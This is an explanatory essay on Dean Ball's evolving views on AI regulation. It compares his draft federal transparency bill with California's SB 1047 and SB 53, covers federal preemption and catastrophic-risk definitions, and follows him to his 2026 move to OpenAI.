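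The Action Plan took a milder line on the states. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), opposes sending AI-related federal money to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but it also opposes federal interference with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Agencies with discretionary AI funding would consider a state's regulatory climate and limit the money if state rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would also examine whether state AI rules hindered its own work.

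The funding clause would leave every state law in force, but *Trump's AI strategy trades guardrails for growth in race against China*, a news article from that July, treated it as a new route to the moratorium's goal, since the moratorium had also used federal broadband grants to make states comply. The clause is dangerous because the plan leaves "burdensome" and "prudent" undefined. Reason Foundation warned that agencies could reward or punish states as they saw fit, and gave the example of a $100 million program of university research grants.

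The plan says the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It assigns testing for these risks to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It would not require developers to submit their models or publish their safety plans, although Ball had supported transparency requirements in his paper with Ramakrishnan.

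The plan is firmer about biology. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this instead of taking their word for it. Suppliers would also share data on suspicious customers. On cybersecurity, the plan calls for a center to spread warnings about AI-related threats among operators of critical infrastructure, and encourages those operators to use AI in their own defense.

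These passages closely match what Ball wanted in 2024, when he praised DNA screening as a control applied at the right point and argued for better cyberdefense rather than rules on models. The support for open models also matches his views, so he probably influenced these parts, although other officials could easily have held the same views. Other parts more clearly reflect the administration's wider politics, such as the instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk.

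The plan also recommended that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covered the same subject, and Ball has said that he and colleagues worked on drafting it. He has not said which parts were his, but he later singled out its disclosure concept and reused it in his own bill.

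### The bill he drafted afterwards

Ball announced his draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, on Hyperdimensional in October 2025. In *Be It Enacted*, he proposed a trade in which large AI developers would accept two permanent disclosure duties and Congress would block certain state laws for three years.

The first duty is to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. This duty applies to any developer that has spent $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested $1 billion in a single year, so the duty now covers smaller companies. The developer chooses its own capability thresholds, and the framework must set them out along with the developer's tests and safeguards and the conditions under which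 it would stop training or releasing a model. The framework must also cover protection against theft and risks from models the company uses only internally.

The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The possible causes include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, models that commit serious crimes with little human involvement, and models that evade their developer's control. Ball included the last two even though he had mocked them as science fiction in April 2024.

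Ball's draft would require developers to publish a model spec if they average 25 million monthly users in the United States and minors may foreseeably use their products, or if they make language models designed mainly for children. The spec must state the model's goals, the rules it may never break and whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. An annex must describe how the company protects minors, including from sexual content and encouragement to self-harm. Ball thought these questions worried American families most, but his draft would not tell companies how to answer them.

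Ball used separate tests because the two groups of companies differ. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, probably has enough users that it should publish a model spec, but spends too little on research to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but plans to release nothing until it has built a system far beyond human ability. Ball wanted to know how it handles catastrophic risk, but saw no use in a model spec while it has no product.

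The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce both duties, treating a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice. It could seek civil penalties and make narrow rules on matters such as counting users. The draft doesn't expressly require a company to follow its published framework, but the FTC can already pursue companies that mislead the public about their own conduct.

Ball's draft omits some of what he had supported a year earlier. It has no whistleblower protections, which he and Kokotajlo had included among their four measures. It also doesn't directly require companies to report incidents to the government, only to describe their own procedures and reporting commitments. All that remains of his proposal for licensed private regulators is a requirement that a developer's framework say when it will use independent evaluators.

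The draft also drops the immunity from lawsuits, because Ball had come to trust the common law more. It would have courts consider how a developer distributed its model and whether anyone had "material control" over it when the harm occurred. That could help developers of open models, who lose control of a model once people download it, but it would not give them a defense.

### What would have happened to state law

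For three years, no state would be able to "adopt or enforce" new obligations on AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. The ban would cover only obligations that regulate how developers build, train, evaluate or release models.

Disclosure mandates include any requirement to disclose a system's capabilities, limitations or safety assessments. California had signed SB 53, whose central duty is to publish a safety framework, only weeks before. Ball wrote that his own framework requirement built on SB 53, yet his draft would probably have suspended that law. In the post, he says that states may not have such laws "enacted" during the three years, which would leave SB 53 in force. But the draft itself uses the word "enforce", which covers existing laws too. A lawyer for California could reply that the ban covers only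 "new" obligations. But if that means laws passed after the federal act, the ban on adopting them would already block nearly all of them, and "enforce" would add little.

The draft would replace much of the state law it suspends. Developers would still have to publish frameworks under a federal duty that continues after the three-year suspension, when California could resume enforcing its own law, SB 53. But the state would probably lose its requirement for a report on each new frontier model, which has no direct equivalent in the draft. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they govern how a company treats its employees. It is less clear whether the state could still require developers to report safety incidents, because that is a disclosure mandate but not obviously a rule about building or releasing a model.

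The four areas in which the draft preempts state law don't include a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm or a duty to be able to shut a model down. A state could therefore pass the parts of SB 1047 that Ball had fought, but would lose the power to make developers publish safety plans, the part he had wanted to keep. A court might find that the federal act displaced a state law imposing these duties by implication, because the act's opening section refers to a uniform national framework for developers. Ball wrote that states could not pass laws making AI developers change their systems to serve local customers, but his four areas don't go that far. He called his choice of areas imperfect.

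The draft bill also would not have stopped much of what Ball disliked in Colorado's original act. It preserves state laws on how businesses use AI, and Colorado's act required deployers to run risk management programs and complete impact assessments. The draft would not have helped the owner with a pile of résumés unless the business trained or fine-tuned its own model.

### The case against the trade

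Ball accepted a general objection from Charlie Bullock, a legal scholar of AI, who had argued that preemption suits fields where people agree on the best way to regulate, and that there is no such agreement about AI. Ball wrote that supporters of preemption were seeking "the destination without the travel", and that it is hard to know what to preempt before knowing what to do.

Ball replied that the same ignorance is a reason to stop the states from acting too early. Even if their laws did not conflict, he thought their number and variety would distract developers and eventually limit the technology. This argument supports a pause, and the three-year limit fits it far better than the ten years Congress had considered. The argument also assumes that waiting does little harm. In 2024 Ball had admitted that the main risk of waiting was a panicked law after something went wrong, and blocking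 state laws for three years does nothing to reduce that risk.

The exchange looks least even on mental health. States could not require developers to design or test their chatbots to reduce compulsive use or the risk of self-harm. In return, the public would get an account of the company's intentions and of its protections for minors, with no annex for adults. Ball relied on the courts to fill the gap, and wrote that the common law was already giving people redress for harm from AI. Lawsuits like the Raines' can provide that redress, and the threat of them gives companies a reason to be careful, but a family can sue only after it has been harmed. EFF saw the same weakness in leaving discrimination to existing law.

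Ball wrote that his doubts about preemption's political prospects in Congress had grown since he left government. In June 2026, another federal proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was still a discussion draft.

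## His support for SB 53, and how others read the change

Ball's federal draft built on a California law that he had praised before it passed. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to propose rules for frontier models. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025, according to a press release from the California State Senate. Wiener turned the group's recommendations into SB 53, which an analysis by the California Legislature called "much narrower than its predecessor". The state Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

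### What the law requires

SB 53 covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

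A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a frontier model, it must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

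The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

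SB 53 requires all frontier developers, large or small, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to manage such risks. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks, and Ball and Kokotajlo had called those protections close to ideal. The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators heavily edited SB 53's protections after opponents objected to early drafts.

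The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause names only large developers. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* points out that the law does not forbid a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests. A large developer would still break the law if it released such a model after promising in its framework not to, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

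### What Ball said about it

Ball could not comment on state bills while he worked for the federal government. On August 21, 2025, soon after leaving, he reviewed SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*. He called both bills technically sophisticated and said they matched policies he had advocated, including transparency and rules aimed at companies instead of models. He liked that developers would write their own safety protocols without needing government approval. He also hoped the bills would give America a lighter standard than the European Union's code of practice for AI, and that other governments might adopt the American standard. SB 53 kept a computing threshold of the kind he and Ramakrishnan had criticized, but he did not object to it.

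Ball had many complaints about the bills. They dealt with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which were not the main AI harms people were experiencing, and they assumed that frontier AI meant software, though by 2030 it might mean robots. Later legislatures could easily turn a requirement to describe safety procedures into rules dictating them. He feared that outside audits, which SB 53 then required from 2030, would decline into box-checking, and that SB 53's definition of a safety incident would produce "a ton" of reports. He couldn't quite see whom the laws would help. Even so, he thought governments should take unlikely disasters seriously, and he found these "believable enough".

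Legislators soon removed or changed several provisions he disliked. By early September they had dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The final law also limits the deception clause in nearly the way Ball had suggested. It leaves out a passage he had called "rather prescriptive", which would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, whom they would notify after an incident and how fast they would act. Technology companies were lobbying against the bill at the time, so the changes are poor evidence of Ball's influence.

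Ball then put most of that passage into his own bill. His October draft requires a company to describe in its framework whom it notifies, how quickly it acts and whether it can shut down the copies it hosts. The draft's definition of a safety incident also includes deception by a model, without the limit he had wanted California to add. The missing limit matters less in a draft with no direct reporting duty, but he seems to have been less bothered by these details than by the prospect of a state legislature adding to them.

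In early September, Ball told Transformer he was roughly 75 percent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on September 29. In the same article, Ball said the bill would not settle most people's worries about AI, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". He was warmer in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, published while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. There he called it a "victory for reasonable voices".

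After the signing, Ball compared SB 53 with California's other new laws in Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye*. Newsom had signed eight AI bills that session, and Ball thought SB 53 was arguably among the mildest. He was much angrier about AB 325, on pricing software. He suggested it might apply to a bed and breakfast owner who uses a cheap tool to track nearby hotels' rates. The clause he quoted forbids coercing someone else to adopt a recommended price, so that owner is probably safe, though Ball complained that the law never defines coercion. He also objected to AB 853, which makes sites that host AI models enforce another California law on labeling AI-generated content. He wrote that libertarians in technology had ignored such laws because they were busy fighting the AI safety community over SB 53.

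Ball praised how Wiener's bill was written and accepted its main requirement, the published framework. Whether he endorsed it is less clear. His phrase "worth doing" comes close, but in these statements he never asked legislators to pass the bill or Newsom to sign it. Within weeks of the signing, he proposed a federal law that would probably have suspended SB 53 for three years.

### Two companies under three texts

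Two hypothetical companies show how far Ball's own proposal differed from both California bills. One is an independent lab with no revenue that has spent $1.2 billion on AI research over three years. It has trained one model, using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. The other is a chatbot firm with 30 million monthly US users, some of them teenagers. It spends little on research and cheaply fine-tunes a model someone else trained. The duties under SB 1047 come from its final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

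| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Ball's federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for coverage | A model trained with over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | A model trained with over 10^26 operations; revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | $1 billion of AI research spending in 36 months for a framework; 25 million monthly US users for a model spec |
| The lab's duties | Reasonable care, a published safety protocol, means of shutdown, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection | A basic report on each model it releases, incident reports within 15 days or 24 hours, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | A published safety framework |
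| The chatbot firm's duties | None | None | A published model spec, with an annex on protecting minors |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Civil penalties sought by the FTC |

SB 1047 would have fined the lab about $10 million for a first violation that did harm, even if its model only just passed the cost threshold. SB 53 does not require the lab to publish a safety framework, because the lab has no revenue, and the penalty clause does not fine it for failing to report an incident. Ball's draft would require the lab to publish a framework before it had sold anything, a rule he wanted for companies like Safe Superintelligence. In this case, his draft would require more openness about safety than SB 53 does.

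SB 53 is stricter than Ball's draft for a company like OpenAI or Google, because it includes duties that he left out.

Only Ball's draft covers the chatbot firm, and it does so because the firm fine-tunes its model. If the firm rented a finished model from another company, it would probably count as a deployer under the draft and have no obligations. A popular app for teenagers could avoid the model spec that way.

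Ball's draft also defines catastrophic risk more broadly than SB 53 in one respect. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, while Ball's draft counts any cyberattack of sufficient scale, including one by criminals who use a model as a tool. He had named cybercrime as his top worry in May 2024.

### His view of the danger since 2025

By October 2025, Ball thought the evidence of danger was good enough to justify a law. He wrote in *Be It Enacted* that real-world evidence showed frontier models could provide "meaningful uplift", or real help to an attacker, in cyberoffense and synthetic biology. He acknowledged that nobody knew how or when the harm would come, but thought the risk deserved "modest policy action". In 2024 he had told a reader worried about anthrax that knowing how to do a dangerous thing is only a small part of doing it.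 Both statements can be true, since a model can help an attacker without supplying everything the attacker needs. By 2025 he thought that partial help was reason enough to make developers explain their precautions.

After leaving the White House, Ball discussed these risks with Robert Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and takes AI risk very seriously. According to Wiblin's summary, Ball called AI-assisted bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously", and thought it very likely that some form of superintelligence would arrive in under 20 years. He also worried about the power AI companies would have if they came to be worth $50 trillion.

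Wiblin asked Ball how he could believe all this and oppose most AI regulation. Ball answered that he feared locking society into a bad arrangement and so bringing about the world he wanted to avoid. He also said that democratic governments are meant to react to what people want, not to act ahead of them. The first answer fits his support for published frameworks, which companies can revise as they learn. The second is open to the problem Calvin raised in 2024, that AI may change faster than a government can react.

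He moved further in June 2026, in an interview shortly before he started at OpenAI, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He said models with "scary cyber capabilities" had arrived about when he expected. He thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, would probably be gradual, but he wanted to be careful about it. He was interested in having the FTC announce that it would not treat a narrow agreement among AI companies to slow down as a cartel. On open models, which he had defended fiercely in 2024, he called himself a "spiritual supporter" but said the economics and national security realities were "pretty rough".

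### Secret tests and a job at OpenAI

In the same interview, Ball worried at length about the government gaining a monopoly on frontier AI. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Ball said he would have resigned over this if he had still been in the administration. An executive order of June 1, 2026 had also created an officially voluntary program for testing models before release. The government planned to classify the details, and intelligence agencies would do most of the testing.

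Ball argued that this was really a licensing system. On June 26, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. The administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model at the time, and OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT 5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he added that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, so every week of delay is expensive.

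That post is consistent with what he wrote in 2024 about the Frontier Model Division, which he feared would have vague standards and broad discretion. But he had a stake in the matter by the time he wrote the post. Eight days earlier, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) had reported that he was joining OpenAI, one of the two companies whose models the government was holding back.

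Ball had meanwhile become more relaxed about state AI laws, some of which he had wanted Congress to suspend eight months earlier. In the June interview, The Cognitive Revolution found him optimistic about states as laboratories for AI policy. He pointed to the converging transparency rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, and to the spread of independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that audit AI developers. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, SB 315's audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The audits dropped from SB 53 would have done the same, and in August 2025 Ball had feared they would become box-checking. He still considered some state laws a mess, particularly Illinois' ban on AI therapy.

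Ball announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he would join OpenAI on July 6 as head of Strategic Futures. His small team reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and works on catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, jobs, and the company's relations with government. Its work covers both legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal rules. He joined mainly because he expected AI companies to make some of the most important decisions about AI themselves, and thought he could no longer understand those decisions from outside.

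Many of those decisions concern models that a company uses before releasing them, and rules triggered by a release do not apply to that use. SB 53 and Ball's own draft both cover some of this internal use.

### How other people read him

Most commentary on SB 53 was about the law itself, and those who mentioned Ball mainly cited him as evidence that it was moderate. Project Liberty (2025), which publishes a technology policy newsletter, quoted his praise and introduced him as "a key figure in the effort for an AI regulation moratorium". That description makes his praise sound like a change of position, though he claims no part in the moratorium effort in his own accounts.

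Other safety advocates commented on the law or its opponents rather than on Ball. Calvin, by then at Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, told Transformer that some of the bill's critics were "just never going to be happy". He was referring to the industry's complaints, not to Ball, who had already praised the bill. Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Ball's draft had proposed something similar for safety frameworks, though in exchange for limits on what states could do. Wiblin, in his question, addressed Ball more directly, as someone whose fears are hard to reconcile with his politics.

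Opponents of regulation argued against SB 53, which Ball had declined to do. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies saw the bill as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned that it could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", after the California environmental law that many blame for blocking new housing. A policy analyst writing for the trade group Chamber of Progress said the bill punished missing paperwork instead of harm. Ball shared the concern about a slippery slope but thought SB 53 itself was acceptable.

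Ball was closer to these opponents in 2024. The newsletter From the New World describes a federal bill that its author wrote with Ball and Van Linberg to stop states from passing laws like SB 1047, which they regarded as de facto bans on open research. Ball's 2025 draft abandons much of that position, since it would not expressly stop a state from imposing a duty of reasonable care on developers.

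Some readers saw Ball's job at OpenAI as political. The Next Web (2026) called him a "policy operator" and described his hiring as part of OpenAI's preparations to go public. Kwon said that he and Ball would not always agree, "which is a good thing". Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, was pleasantly surprised that Ball had kept the freedom to write in public.

The timing is evidence against the idea that OpenAI bought Ball's support for SB 53. He praised the bill in August 2025, ten months before the company announced his hiring. That August, OpenAI was asking Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by signing up to European or federal rules. OpenAI changed its position before Ball arrived. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the company's federal blueprint of June 2, 2026 would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into national law.

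Ball's writing from July 2026 onward is harder to weigh because he writes as an OpenAI employee. He says nobody at the company will approve or edit his newsletter, and that he can disagree with OpenAI in public, though he expects no stark disagreements. He also says legal barriers may keep him from commenting on lawsuits against OpenAI. That could include cases like Raine v. OpenAI, which he discussed freely a year earlier.
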